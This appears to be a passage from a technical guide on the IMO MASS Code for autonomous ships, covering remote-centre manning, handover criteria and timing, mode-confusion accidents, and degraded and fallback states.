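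A master who boards the ship doesn't have to steer it, because IMO allows people on board and remote operators to share a watch if the lines of authority are clear. The remote operator can continue to supervise the software, but the master must be able to intervene, so the ship needs at least a small control position on board. Jung and colleagues assume that a crew trained in ship safety must accompany riding crews or passengers, so a single repair could put several people on board.

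The same condition applies to an ordinary arrival. When the mooring team boards at the harbour entrance, either a master must board with it or a member of the team must be qualified to take command.

Read literally, the condition would require a master on board whenever a technician was working on the ship at the berth, because it makes no exception for ships in port. This weakens the case for moving repairs there. The condition would also require a master on board when a pilot boards or the ship rescues survivors, but a master ashore couldn't join the ship at short notice after a rescue.

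The condition probably makes most sense if it covers only people the company chooses to put on board, but the wording does not limit it to them. A company should agree with the Administration which visits count, then include a mode for each kind of visit it expects.

### Manning documents for the ship and the centre

In a minimum safe manning document, the Administration states the smallest crew with which a ship may operate. Under the Code, the ship has one of these documents and the remote centre has another for operating that ship. The document should specify whether someone on board or a remote operator fills each position.

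A remote operations centre (ROC) that operates several ships has a separate manning document for each. It also needs a plan for watchkeeping and other tasks across all of them, which IMO calls the MASS ROC Master Plan. ("Master" here does not refer to the ship's master.) Every Administration that issued one of the manning documents has to approve the plan. For example, a centre with two Norwegian-flagged ships and one Danish-flagged ship would need three manning documents and one plan approved by both governments.

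The plan is necessary because each document covers only one ship. If all three require a navigator on watch, neither the documents nor the Code specifies whether the centre needs three navigators or whether one can meet the requirement for all three ships. The plan therefore has to specify this, and the two Administrations may disagree. If Denmark wants a dedicated navigator for its ship, the company may have to rearrange the watches for the Norwegian ships as well.

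There must be enough crew for degraded states, fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation. A useful test of a plan for three ships is to check who would still be looking after the other two if one had a fire.

### Whether a remote centre counts as part of the bridge

STCW, the convention on training and watchkeeping, requires the officer in charge of a navigational watch to be physically on the bridge or in a directly associated location, such as the chartroom. A remote operator who keeps the watch from an office would breach this rule unless the office counts as a directly associated location.

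Under paragraph 14.1.3 of the Code, an Administration may consider a remote centre "a directly associated location to the navigational bridge", or part of the machinery space, so that the watchkeeping provisions can also apply to remote operators.

One delegation objected during the committee's session in May 2026. According to IMO's report, it argued that the new text should not change mandatory requirements such as those for bridge watches, though it accepted that interpretations might vary. It also said there was not yet enough experience of how remote centres perform to decide whether one could count as directly associated with the bridge, and it wanted a careful assessment based on the experience-building phase. The committee referred the question to its working group, which reaffirmed the text, and the paragraph became part of the adopted Code.

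The objection is strong as a matter of language. An officer in a chartroom can be back on the bridge in seconds, whereas a remote operator may be hundreds of kilometres away. But a strict reading would prevent remote operators from keeping a watch alone, leaving governments little chance to gather the experience the delegation wanted. The adopted wording is a reasonable compromise because it leaves the decision to each Administration.

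The Code does not fully protect a shipowner, because it is non-mandatory and can't amend STCW. A country whose ports the ship visits could therefore read the convention more strictly than the ship's own Administration does. A company should ask about this before choosing its route. The committee has agreed to develop guidance on training, certification and watchkeeping during the experience-building phase, and mandatory standards later.

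### Who works in a remote centre

In their study for EMSA, Jung and colleagues listed the tasks involved in running the three kinds of ship, classified them using ISO's four control modes and grouped them into roles. They reasoned that a person who is berthing one ship can't monitor others at the same time, so direct control and fleet monitoring need different people.

| Role | Main work |
|---|---|
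| Fleet supervisor | Oversees all the ships and operators; decides in critical situations |
| Senior navigator | Takes direct control, for example to berth a ship |
| Navigator | Monitors ships and detects dangerous situations |
| Senior engineer | Analyses failures and coordinates maintenance |
| Engineer | Checks and operates technical systems |
| System administrator | Keeps the computers, data and communications working |

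For ships with no crew, the centre needs at least four people per shift: the supervisor, a senior navigator, a senior engineer and the system administrator. The two seniors can also do the work of the navigator and engineer. If the centre runs day and night and its staff work 40 hours a week, each position needs 168 / 40 = 4.2 people. Four positions therefore need about 17 people, before allowing for holidays and illness.

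The number of people per shift depends heavily on the timetable. In the study's ferry example, four ships berth or leave at the same time, so the centre needs four senior navigators and a fifth in reserve. Two people monitoring, two senior engineers, a supervisor and a system administrator bring the total to 11 for the four ships. Feeders spend longer at sea, so a centre with six of them needs fewer people for direct control and more for monitoring.

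The feeder example allows two ships to berth at once but provides one person for direct control, which conflicts with the study's own reasoning about divided attention. The supervisor, who must hold a senior navigator's qualification, could control the second ship, but then nobody would be overseeing the rest of the fleet.

The fleet supervisor is also hard to reconcile with the Code, which IMO adopted more than two years after the study. Jung and colleagues chose the title "fleet supervisor" instead of "master" because one supervisor may be responsible for several ships. The Code requires a master for every ship but does not specify how many ships one person may command. A company that uses the study's structure must still name a master for each ship, and should ask the Administration whether the supervisor can be master of all of them.

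The study found that remote operators need nearly all of the qualifications that STCW requires of officers at sea. It proposes 15 weeks of additional teaching and 15 weeks of on-the-job training for the basic level, then another 15 weeks of teaching and eight weeks of on-the-job training for the advanced level. A senior navigator would therefore need 53 weeks of training beyond the seagoing certificates. IMO likewise expects at least STCW-level qualifications and further training in remote operation, but does not specify how long that training should last.

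Jung and colleagues present their curricula as proposals for discussion. The study's staffing examples are also a starting point, useful mainly for finding the busiest moment in a timetable.

### Pilots, tugs and other outside parties

Some of the people who help bring a ship into port work for neither the ship nor the centre. IMO calls them third parties and defines them as not involved in the ship's operations. This definition is a little artificial, because a tug pushing the bow affects where the ship goes. Paragraph 8.6.2 calls for the other personnel involved in a control action to be identified, and the ConOps template calls for a description of how people will interact with third parties, so the writer should name these third parties in each mode that depends on them.

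| Outside party | What the mode should specify |
|---|---|
| Pilot, who advises on local waters | Whether the pilot is on board, in the centre or elsewhere ashore; who carries out the advice |
| Tugs | Who or what takes the towline on board, and who orders its release |
| Linesmen, who handle ropes on the quay | How they contact the operator, and who can stop the winches |
| Vessel traffic service, which monitors and advises ships near a port | Who answers its calls, and by what route |
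| Cargo terminal | Who can stop loading in an emergency |

The pilot's location affects the rest of the mode. A pilot on board can see and feel what the ship is doing, but the master should then be on board too. Braga and Fjørtoft also consider remote pilotage, in which the pilot connects to the ship and its centre from elsewhere. A remote pilot doesn't need to board, but has the same limited view as the remote operator, and the pilot's advice may reach the ship through two links instead of one.

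Tug crews and linesmen normally rely on a crew member who can see them. If nobody is on deck, a remote operator may start a winch without noticing a linesman beside the rope. Braga and Fjørtoft point out that both groups will have to adapt their procedures, including how they handle towlines and when they release them. The ship's ConOps can't ensure this by itself, so the company needs an agreement with each port.

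Traffic services and other ships usually call by radio, which has a limited range. The ship therefore has to receive each call and pass it to the remote centre, and if the link between them broke, the centre would lose the radio as well as the controls. A direct telephone line to the centre would provide a back-up for calls from the traffic service, but not for calls from a nearby ship. This is a serious gap because the navigators consulted by Jung and colleagues considered communication the most demanding part of a sea passage, with frequent misunderstandings between ships.

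Some coastal countries may also want a local centre to take responsibility while the ship is in their waters, as Braga and Fjørtoft expect. The ConOps would then have to name that centre, and the company could not assume that the local centre has the equipment to do everything the ship's own centre can.

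## Switching from one mode to another

A ship with several modes has to change between them while moving, sometimes at short notice and sometimes because equipment has failed. During the change, work passes from software to a person, from one person to another, or between ship and shore. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* found that unsafe human control actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. A ConOps therefore needs to describe the changes as carefully as the modes.

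### What starts a change

Most changes of mode have one of four triggers. On the container ship they might look like this:

| Trigger | Example | Usual warning |
|---|---|---|
| Planned change at a phase boundary | The ship approaches the fairway, where a remote operator steers | Hours |
| A condition nears a system's limit | Fog thickens, and the cameras will soon detect small boats too late | Minutes |
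| An operator's choice | The remote operator dislikes the software's route past some fishing boats | Up to the operator |
| A fault | A camera fails | Possibly none |

The triggers differ mainly in how much time they leave. A company can arrange a planned change for a quiet moment with the right person at the controls, whereas a fault may come at a bad time. Some events can fall under either of the first two triggers. If the forecast predicts fog at 03:00, the company can schedule the change for 02:30 and avoid a hurried one.

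IMO wants an alert when a system critical to the ship's operation exceeds its operational design domain (ODD) or "is about to exceed" it. Only the early alert gives the operator time to prepare.

A remote operator who is uneasy about what the software is doing shouldn't have to wait for a measured threshold to be crossed before taking control, because waiting would waste time. The operator should give control back only when conditions suit the software. The Code calls for the design documents to specify what must be in place before anyone activates a system, and those preconditions can serve as the criteria for handing control back.

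*A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) treats transitions between operator and automation as a designed feature of the ship, separate from fallback states. An ordinary change of mode is not a failure, and a company that counted every handover as one would have a reason to discourage operators from taking over.

### Writing a criterion that the ship can measure

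Suppose the container ship's remote operator may be on call in clear weather but has to watch the screen continuously in fog. A rule such as "watch continuously in poor visibility" leaves each operator to decide what counts as poor, and software can't apply it. A measurable version would be "If the visibility sensor reads less than 2 nautical miles for one minute, the operator returns to the screen." This specifies the instrument, the threshold, how long the reading has to last and what the operator must then do.

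The 2-mile figure should include a safety margin. In this invented example, the operator has to be watching by the time visibility falls to 1 mile. Fog on the route can reduce visibility by up to 0.2 miles a minute. The reading has to last one minute, and the operator then needs two minutes to return and understand the situation, so visibility could fall by 0.6 miles before the operator is ready. The sensor may also read up to 0.4 miles too high, which brings the total to 2 miles.

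Threshold = 1 + (0.2 × 3) + 0.4 = 2 nautical miles

The calculation works only if the fog thickens gradually. When a ship enters a fog bank, visibility can drop from five miles to almost nothing in a few seconds. The ConOps therefore also needs a criterion based on advance information, such as a forecast or a warning from the vessel traffic service.

A single threshold can also make the ship switch repeatedly between modes. Suppose readings taken ten minutes apart are 2.3, 1.9, 2.1, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9 and 2.4 miles. With one threshold at 2 miles, the mode changes six times in an hour, and each change is another chance for a mistake. If the operator must start watching when the reading falls below 2 miles but may stop only when it rises above 3, the mode changes once. Engineers call this gap between thresholds hysteresis, and thermostats use it to stop boilers from switching on and off every few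 seconds.

The gap should be wider than the sensor's error and the usual fluctuations. With a wide gap, the operator sometimes watches unnecessarily, but this is much less serious than failing to notice a boat. The time periods can also differ. One minute of poor visibility might bring the operator back to the screen, while the operator might go back on call only after 30 minutes of good visibility.

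When a mode has several limits, the ship should leave that mode if any one of them is broken and return only when all of them are satisfied. For example, the operator might have to watch continuously if visibility falls below two miles, if more than eight ships are within six miles, or if a radar fails. Going back on call would require visibility above three miles, fewer than six ships within that distance of six miles, and both radars working. It also seems sensible to let software start a change that brings a person in, but to require a person's approval for a change that takes one away.

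Criteria based on position need a margin too. At 12 knots the container ship covers a mile in five minutes, so a handover that can take ten minutes has to start at least two miles before the fairway. The ConOps should also specify the last point at which the operator can accept control before the ship must enter a fallback state.

### A handover step by step

As the container ship nears the fairway, remote operator 1 takes over the steering from the software:

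| Step | What happens | If the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The software alerts the operator that the planned change is due | The alert goes to another operator |
| Check of readiness | The operator is free and at the right station, and the link can carry the data that remote steering needs | The software keeps steering and the ship slows down |
| Transfer of information | The display shows the ship's course and speed, nearby traffic, faults and the software's next planned action | The operator asks for more time |
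| Acceptance | The operator presses a button, and the ship begins to follow the operator's commands | The software keeps control |
| Confirmation | The ship reports who has control, and the operator makes a small change of course to check | The operator uses the independent override |

An operator should have to accept control deliberately. If the software handed over control whenever nobody objected, it could give control to an operator who had left the room.

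Information that the sensors don't record is often the hardest to transfer. For example, an officer may have agreed by radio to let another ship pass ahead, and whoever takes over needs to know. The survey of master mariners by Wróbel and colleagues suggests that existing equipment is poor at conveying such information. The masters recalled the most stressful time a junior officer had called them to the bridge. Of the 37 who answered, 27 rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 rated the bridge's messages and alarms as effective. When software hands over control, there may be no officer to explain the situation. The survey covered ordinary bridge alarms, so a display designed for handovers might do better.

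The receiving station's controls must also match the ship's current settings. If the rudder is 5 degrees to starboard and the operator's lever is centred, the ship will start to straighten when the operator accepts control, although nobody has ordered it to.

In an emergency, such as when the ship is turning towards a boat, the operator should take over first and gather the remaining information afterwards. This is why IMO wants the override to work immediately. The ConOps therefore needs a short procedure for urgent takeovers as well as the full one, and operators need to practise both.

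Command can pass from one person to another without changing who steers. At the harbour entrance, a master boards with the mooring team and takes command from the master ashore, while the remote operator continues to steer. When command passes to a remote centre, within a centre or between two centres, the Code calls for enough time, resources and procedures for the new master to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship. That provision doesn't mention command passing from a centre to the ship, which is what happens at the harbour entrance. The general requirement to give crew and remote operators "ample time" still applies, and a company would be wise to use the same procedure in both directions.

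### Keeping control in one place, without a gap

Paragraph 18.2.5 of the Code sets five conditions for transferring operation between control stations, remote centres and the ship:

- They can transfer and synchronise all the necessary information.
- Transfer remains safe and secure during a failure, recovery or emergency at the centre or station.
- Nobody can exercise control from more than one location at the same time.
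- The centre and the ship both clearly show where control currently is.
- The ship does not lose control during the transfer.

The single-location condition is hard to apply literally. On the container ship, a remote operator steers while the mooring team works the winches on board, so people control the ship from two places. IMO expressly allows crew and remote operators to share a watch, and the table in the ship's record lists a location for each function. The condition therefore makes most sense if it applies to each function separately, so that the ship can be steered from only one location at a time and a given winch can be worked from only one. The display should then also show where each function is controlled from.

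Transferring control between stations without a gap or an overlap is difficult. If the old station gives up control before the new one accepts it, nobody is steering in between. If the new station starts before the old one stops, the ship may receive conflicting commands. One solution is for a computer on the ship to keep the only valid record of which station has control. The computer follows the old station's commands until the new station accepts control, then switches in a single step and ignores any further commands from the old one.

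Messages can still go missing. Suppose the new station's acceptance reaches the ship, but the ship's confirmation gets lost. The ship is now waiting for commands from an operator who doesn't know they have control. Sending more confirmations makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because the last message can always be the one that fails. The ship therefore needs to repeat its status continuously, and both stations should treat an out-of-date status as a warning.

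A centre that has failed, for example through a power cut, can't release control, so the back-up centre must be able to take over without its agreement. The same applies if an intruder gets into a centre's computers, and for that case IMO wants a separate way to cut off the centre's communications and control. Another location may then take over, or the ship enters a fallback state. The centre should not be reconnected until somebody has confirmed that it is secure.

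With this emergency route, if the connection between two centres breaks while both can still reach the ship, each may conclude that the other has failed and try to take over. The ship's computer needs a rule for choosing between them, such as keeping the current centre in control while its link works, unless the company has reported a security breach.

A back-up centre also needs approval in advance. Under the Code, a centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates, and the ship's record lists the centres approved to work with it. If a centre suddenly loses power, the company can transfer the ship only to another centre approved for that ship.

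### The timing rule

How early a handover has to start depends on how long the operator takes to respond. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, expressed Rødseth's 2018 condition for constrained autonomy with two quantities. The maximum response time (TMR) is the longest an operator needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline (TDL) is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship or system safe. The rule is:

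TDL > TMR

In their 2023 paper, Rødseth and Wennersberg defined the deadline as how far ahead the automation can reliably predict that it won't need the operator. This is more demanding than requiring only that the ship be safe for that long. Even if a ship will be safe for the next ten minutes, the operator can't rely on that unless the software can predict it.

The conditions in which the rule holds form the *constrained autonomy domain*, which is smaller than the ODD because the software has to call for help while it can still cope. This gives three ways for people and software to share the work:

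| Conditions | Who is in control | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the constrained autonomy domain | Automation | Respond when it calls |
| Inside the ODD but outside that domain | Operator; the automation can still do the work | Pay continuous attention, with short absences at the operator's own judgement |
| Outside the ODD | Operator, perhaps with help from the automation | Be ready to intervene immediately |

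In the fog example, the 2-mile threshold marks the edge of the constrained autonomy domain. Below it, the software can still steer, but it cannot guarantee the operator enough warning, so the operator has to watch.

Rødseth and Wennersberg use an autopilot to show that the boundary between automatic and autonomous operation depends on more than the steering equipment. An autopilot is autonomous when the operator knows that the sea ahead is clear for long enough. The same autopilot is only automatic among obstacles, because somebody has to keep checking that it is safe to leave it on. Connecting it to a radar that gives enough warning of danger makes it autonomous again.

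Two encounters show how the rule works in practice. Suppose the container ship and a freighter approach each other head-on at 12 knots each, so the distance between them closes at 24 knots. The software detects the freighter at 6 nautical miles, and somebody has to act by the time it is 2 miles away:

(6 − 2) / 24 = 1/6 of an hour = 10 minutes

A small craft approaching at the same speed is harder to detect. The software sees it at 1.5 miles, and action is due by 0.5 miles:

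(1.5 − 0.5) / 24 = 1/24 of an hour = 2.5 minutes

If the software takes 30 seconds to identify the object before it raises the alert, the operator has only two minutes. Slowing the container ship to 6 knots reduces the closing speed to 18 knots, which extends the 2.5 minutes slightly, to 3 minutes 20 seconds.

If a small craft could appear at any moment, the software can never guarantee more than 2.5 minutes, even when the screen is empty. A company that calculates the deadline only from ships the software has already detected will overestimate it.

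Rødseth and Wennersberg think a remote operator could very likely take over in less than a minute. A sleeping crew might need 20 minutes, which they think may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. Using the figures above, the ship would have to detect the small craft at 0.5 + (24 × 20/60) = 8.5 miles to give the crew 20 minutes' warning. It would be hard for any radar to detect a wooden or plastic craft at that distance. This problem affects projects such as BZERO, which, according to *Learning to Swim*, aims for a bridge that needs no watch for eight hours while the crew remains on board.

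The estimate of less than a minute is also uncertain. It is based partly on experiments in which car drivers needed about seven seconds to take over, and it assumes a control room where each operator has up to six ships and colleagues handle the complicated incidents. Unlike a driver, who is already in the car, an operator with six ships first has to remember where the ship is and what it was doing.

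### What studies of takeover times have found

Wróbel and colleagues provide the most useful figures for crew who are away from the bridge. In an online questionnaire, they asked 47 master mariners how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. A master called by a junior officer is in a similar position to someone called by software, because in both cases the ship has been running without them and they may not know what is wrong.

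The masters' estimates averaged 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances, and the longest were 10 and 30 minutes respectively. The table compares the emergency figures and the two estimates by Rødseth and Wennersberg with the example encounters.

| Person taking over | Response time | Freighter: 10 minutes available | Small craft: 2.5 minutes available |
|---|---|---|---|
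| Remote operator, estimate | 1 minute | 9 minutes to spare | 1.5 minutes to spare |
| Master called to the bridge, average | 2.9 minutes | 7.1 minutes to spare | 0.4 minutes late |
| Master called to the bridge, longest answer | 10 minutes | Nothing to spare | 7.5 minutes late |
| Sleeping crew, estimate | 20 minutes | 10 minutes late | 17.5 minutes late |

The rule depends on the longest response time, so a company that used the average of 2.9 minutes would approve an arrangement that fails with its slower masters. Choosing more experienced masters doesn't seem to solve this, since the masters' estimates had almost no correlation with their years at sea.

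The masters also recalled particular emergencies. On average, they needed 3.2 minutes to respond to the most recent one and had 10.3 minutes available, compared with 3.1 and 8.1 minutes for the most stressful. They apparently responded about as quickly in both because they couldn't judge the urgency until they reached the bridge, so an alert that shows how much time is left might help. The figures come from the memories of a small group of volunteers, who may have been slower than they remember. The response times also include the walk to the bridge, which a remote operator sitting near the controls wouldn't need.

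Simulator experiments measure performance more directly. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, analysed what appears to be the same experiment that Veitch and colleagues reported, in which navigators and gamers had 20 or 60 seconds to intervene. The vessel was a virtual version of *milliAmpere2*, a small passenger ferry designed to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. The researchers used the results to build a Bayesian network, which estimates how conditions such as time pressure change the probability of an error. The time available had the largest effect on takeovers, followed by task complexity and whether the operator was warned.

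The two papers therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence. The experiment's five conditions, with two settings each, make 32 combinations, so 32 people provide very little data on any one of them. The researchers also chose the time windows, so the results don't establish the longest time an operator might need, which the timing rule requires. An operator also has much less time to respond when a ferry is crossing a canal than when a cargo ship is in open water.

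A faster response to a transfer of control isn't always better. In *Features of the time required by navigator to respond*, Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025) simulated a sudden transfer of control to students, officers and captains. A whiteboard hid the display until the scenario began, so the participants started with no knowledge of the situation. Among those who avoided a collision, students and officers responded relatively quickly to gain time and distance, because they judged that they didn't have enough time to understand the situation. Captains took longer because they assessed it first.

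Both approaches can work, but they give different response times. A company that stops timing at the first movement of the controls will record a short time for an operator who may not yet understand the situation. It should record both when the operator first acts and when they can correctly describe what is happening, then use the longer time in the rule. A companion paper, *Characteristics of Actions Taken by Navigators in Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues, 2025), argues that too little attention has gone to how control can be returned safely to people, and the small number of relevant experiments supports this.

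### Deciding who takes over when there is a crew

When a ship has a crew on board, an operator ashore and software that can steer, any of the three might be able to take over. In *Exploring the MASS-DoA2 control-switching mechanism* (*Journal of Navigation*, 2025), Zhang, Mu and colleagues studied this for ships at IMO's former degree two, which are remotely controlled but have seafarers on board. The researchers considered the division of control among the three ambiguous enough to be a new risk to navigation.

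One study reviewed guidelines for autonomous ships and used the results to design a questionnaire for captains and researchers. The review identified 11 situations in which control might have to switch, and suggested which agent should take over in each and how. It also ranked the agents by priority, and the study combined these findings into a framework for switching control.

An order of priority for who takes control is more useful if it is set for each situation than if it is fixed for the whole ship. If the container ship's communication link slows down in the harbour, the master on board is the obvious choice to take over, provided someone has kept the control position on board ready. If that control position fills with smoke, the remote operator is a better choice. An order of priority also determines who gets control when two people try to take it at once.

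The study is a good source of cases to include in a ConOps, but guidelines and expert opinion can't show that the suggested agent would be ready in time. The study also predates IMO's adoption of the Code, so a company using the framework would have to check it against the newer provisions, including the one that the master must be on board whenever other people are.

### Mode confusion

*Mode confusion* occurs when a person believes that a system is in one mode while it is in another. A familiar command may then have an unexpected effect, or none. Official inquiries into two accidents on conventional naval ships show how this can happen even when the equipment is operating as set.

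On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with the tanker *Alnic MC* near Singapore, and ten sailors died. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the helmsman had been controlling both steering and engine thrust. The commanding officer ordered the crew to leave steering with the helmsman and move thrust control to the station beside the helmsman's. While moving thrust control, the crew unintentionally moved steering control as well. The helmsman found that the wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering.

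The steering still worked, but from the other station. According to the US Navy's report, the rudder moved to the centre when control changed stations. The helmsman had been holding a little starboard rudder to keep the ship straight, so without it the ship began to turn to port. The crew then slowed only one of the two propeller shafts, which made the turn worse. The ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman's report.

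The steering system was in a back-up manual mode that allowed one station to take control without the other's agreement. The NTSB listed this as a contributing factor, but found that the probable cause was a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures.

Only one station could steer at any moment, so the ship would have met the Code's condition about a single location, but the crew didn't know which station it was. The accident therefore supports the conditions about showing the location of control and synchronising information, and the practice of requiring deliberate acceptance. It also shows the danger of letting one station take control on its own, even though a back-up centre needs that ability when the main centre fails. Designers should make this kind of takeover hard to trigger by accident and impossible to overlook.

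The destroyer had no autonomous navigation and its two stations were side by side, so the inquiry can't show how often remote operators would make the same mistake. Distance could make the mistake harder to correct, because an operator ashore can't look across at the other person's controls.

HMNZS *Manawanui*, a New Zealand navy survey and diving ship, ran onto a reef off Samoa on 5 October 2024 and later sank. All 75 people on board survived. The navy's Court of Inquiry found that the crew had left the autopilot engaged when they tried to turn the ship away from land. When the ship didn't respond, they believed its thruster controls had failed. The autopilot kept the ship heading towards the reef. The inquiry also found shortcomings in training, qualifications and risk management.

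The *McCain*'s crew transferred control unintentionally, whereas the *Manawanui*'s crew thought they had control when the autopilot still had it. A display that only shows the current mode may not prevent the second mistake, because people who are sure of the mode have little reason to look. A response to the ignored command would help, such as a message that the autopilot still has control. Designers could instead make any firm movement of the controls disconnect the autopilot, but then someone could disconnect it by accident by leaning on a lever.

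An autopilot doesn't make a ship a MASS, so this accident is evidence about people using simple automation. A MASS may have better displays but also more modes to confuse. The inquiry can't show which would matter more, but it does show that being on the bridge, with a direct view of the land ahead, is not enough to prevent mode confusion.

Problems may be harder to diagnose from the shore. If the container ship doesn't turn when the remote operator orders it to, the software may still have control, the steering may have failed, or the command may not have arrived. These three causes look the same on the screen at first, and the delay in the link makes them harder to tell apart. IMO expects remote operators to know the state of the connection, which systems they can control and where control currently is. The procedure for a ship that doesn't respond should therefore start by checking these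 three things, and the display should show them in one place.

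## Degraded states, fallback states and the risk assessment behind them

A ConOps also has to cover what the ship does when equipment fails or conditions go beyond their limits. IMO arranges this in layers:

| Layer | Applies to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | One system or function | The conditions in which it can work as intended |
| Operational envelope | The whole ship | The capabilities and limits within which the ship may operate |
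| Degraded state | The whole ship | Something has deviated from normal, but the ship is still inside its envelope |
| Fallback state | The whole ship | A predefined state for a ship that can't stay inside its envelope |
| Contingency plan | The whole ship | Predefined actions for when the fallback state is not enough |

The envelope has to allow for every degraded state the designers can reasonably foresee, so they must decide in advance which failures the ship can keep operating after, and under what restrictions.

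### Following one failure through the layers

Suppose the container ship is crossing open water at 12 knots with nobody on board. Software steers and a remote operator is on call. The ship has a long-range radar, a short-range radar and two independent links to the shore.

| Event | State of the ship | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The long-range radar fails | Degraded | The mode changes: the operator watches continuously and the ship slows to 8 knots |
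| One link fails | Degraded | The mode stays the same; a technician starts work on the link |
| The other link fails | Outside its envelope | The ship falls back: it stops and holds its position |
| Strong wind pushes the ship out of its holding area | Beyond its fallback state | The contingency plan starts |

The failed radar is outside its operational design domain (ODD), but the ship is still inside its operational envelope because the company has planned for this failure. After one of the two communication links fails, the other still carries all the data the remote operator needs. But the ship no longer has a backup link, and IMO gives loss of redundancy as an example of a failure that should raise an alert.

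When the second link fails, nobody can supervise the software or take over from it, so no approved mode applies. The ship and the company then have to carry out the contingency plan without being able to communicate with each other. The ship might broadcast a warning by radio while the company calls the coastguard and sends a tug. The plan therefore has to specify beforehand what each will do.

Between losing the second link and coming to a stop, the ship is outside its envelope but not yet in its fallback state. IMO calls this an *unsafe state* if it could directly cause an accident. If the ship slows steadily from 8 knots to a stop in four minutes, it covers about 500 metres, and the software has to keep avoiding other vessels on the way. The limits of the envelope should therefore leave enough time and room to reach the fallback state. IMO also wants an alert as soon as the ship detects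 that it needs to fall back, and another if it cannot.

### How a change of mode differs from a fallback

A ship that changes mode moves from one approved arrangement to another and continues its voyage. If no approved arrangement fits the conditions, the ship enters a fallback state and stays there until one does.

The same physical action can occur in different states. A ship that holds its position while waiting for a berth is operating normally, but one that does so because it has lost its communication link is in a fallback state. Similarly, Kvinnesland and colleagues point out that an autonomous ship is not necessarily in a fallback state when a remote operator has to steer it by hand. It may only be degraded.

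The effect of a failure therefore depends on the mode. If the container ship loses both links while a qualified master is on board and ready to take over, it can change to a mode in which the master has control. If nobody is on board, it has to enter a fallback state.

A company could try to avoid fallbacks by widening the envelope, for example by adding a mode in which the ship sails for an hour with no link and no crew. Such a mode would be hard to reconcile with paragraph 8.7.2, because nobody could take over during that hour.

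### Losing the link to the shore

IMO expects the company to monitor the communication link and expects the ship to enter a fallback state "when necessary". Its provision on security incidents is stricter. A ship that loses communication after an incident should enter an appropriate fallback state and be able to stay there until secure communication and control are restored. It is hard to tell whether a storm or an attacker has cut the link, so the safest design responds to both in the same way.

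Links also drop out for a few seconds at a time, and a ship that stopped at every interruption would endanger others. The timing rule from the previous section helps to set how long the ship should wait before falling back. In the example there, a small craft left 2.5 minutes to act, and a remote operator needed one minute to respond. The operator would therefore be too late if an interruption delayed the alert by more than 1.5 minutes, so the ship should start to fall back sooner than that.

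EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (2022) includes a design for a fleet of three uncrewed container ships, each 80 metres long, analysed on a crossing of 5.7 nautical miles between Horten and Moss in Norway. If a ship loses its communication link, its fallback is to hold its position, unsupervised, until the link returns. Meanwhile it warns other vessels with lights and through AIS, the system by which ships broadcast their identity and position, and notifies the vessel traffic service.

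The ships run on batteries with enough capacity for a return trip and an allowance for contingencies. Holding position uses energy, so this fallback can't last indefinitely, and the ConOps should specify how long it can last in the worst permitted wind. IMO expects the electrical system to sustain the ship's fallback states. The designers estimate that a ship needs more bandwidth while it is moving into a fallback state, which is a problem when a failing link is the reason for the move.

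### Why no fallback is safe everywhere

| Fallback | What it needs | Where it may fail or add danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Propulsion, a reliable position, energy | A busy fairway; strong wind or current |
| Anchor | Shallow water and a suitable seabed | Deep water; near cables or pipelines; a narrow channel |
| Slow down | Working steering and collision avoidance | A strong current, because a slow ship is harder to steer |
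| Continue to a safe area | Working navigation | Anywhere, if the navigation system is what failed |
| Hand over to people | A crew, or a link and a free operator | Anywhere, if the link failed and nobody is on board |

The water on the Norwegian route is up to about 200 metres deep. An anchor chain usually has to be several times as long as the water is deep, so the ship can't anchor in the deepest part. The designers ruled out one harbour of refuge because it was too far from the route. They identified three others with good anchoring at depths of 8 to 40 metres, but a ship that has lost its propulsion can't reach them.

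Stopping can be the worst choice in a fairway, even though it may seem the most cautious. Suppose the container ship loses its link there at 8 knots, with a freighter half a nautical mile behind at the same speed. If the container ship stopped at once, the freighter would reach it in less than four minutes and might have no room to pass. If the container ship instead continued at the same speed for one nautical mile to a waiting area beside the channel, it would arrive in seven and a half minutes and the freighter would be no closer.

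Carrying on requires software that can steer in the fairway, where a remote operator normally steers. The company may have given that job to a person because it didn't trust the software there. Relying on the software for one mile in an emergency could still be reasonable, but only after testing it in that fairway. IMO wants fallback responses to be testable and does not accept a fallback state that creates an intolerable risk.

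### Several fallbacks and their order

Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state "at any time during normal operations". Holding position and continuing to a safe area are not independent, because a power cut that stops the propulsion rules out both. Anchoring doesn't need propulsion, so it is a better second fallback wherever the water is shallow enough.

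The form for the ship's record has a place for the order in which the ship should try its fallbacks, including any differences between modes and voyage phases. The container ship's order might be:

| Phase and mode | First choice | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deep open water, nobody on board | Hold position | Drift, warn other ships and wait for a tow |
| Along the coast, nobody on board | Continue to a sheltered anchorage | Anchor at once |
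| Fairway, remote operator steering | Continue to the waiting area | Anchor at the edge of the channel |

Kvinnesland and colleagues give a longer example for ships that can hold their position with thrusters:

1. The software makes an evasive manoeuvre.
2. The software holds position.
3. A remote operator sets the course and speed, and the software follows them.
4. The operator orders the ship to hold position.
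5. The software idles the thrusters and waits for the operator.
6. The operator steers with a joystick through a back-up controller.
7. The operator controls each thruster directly through another back-up controller.
8. The operator shuts down the thrusters and prepares to anchor or take a tow.

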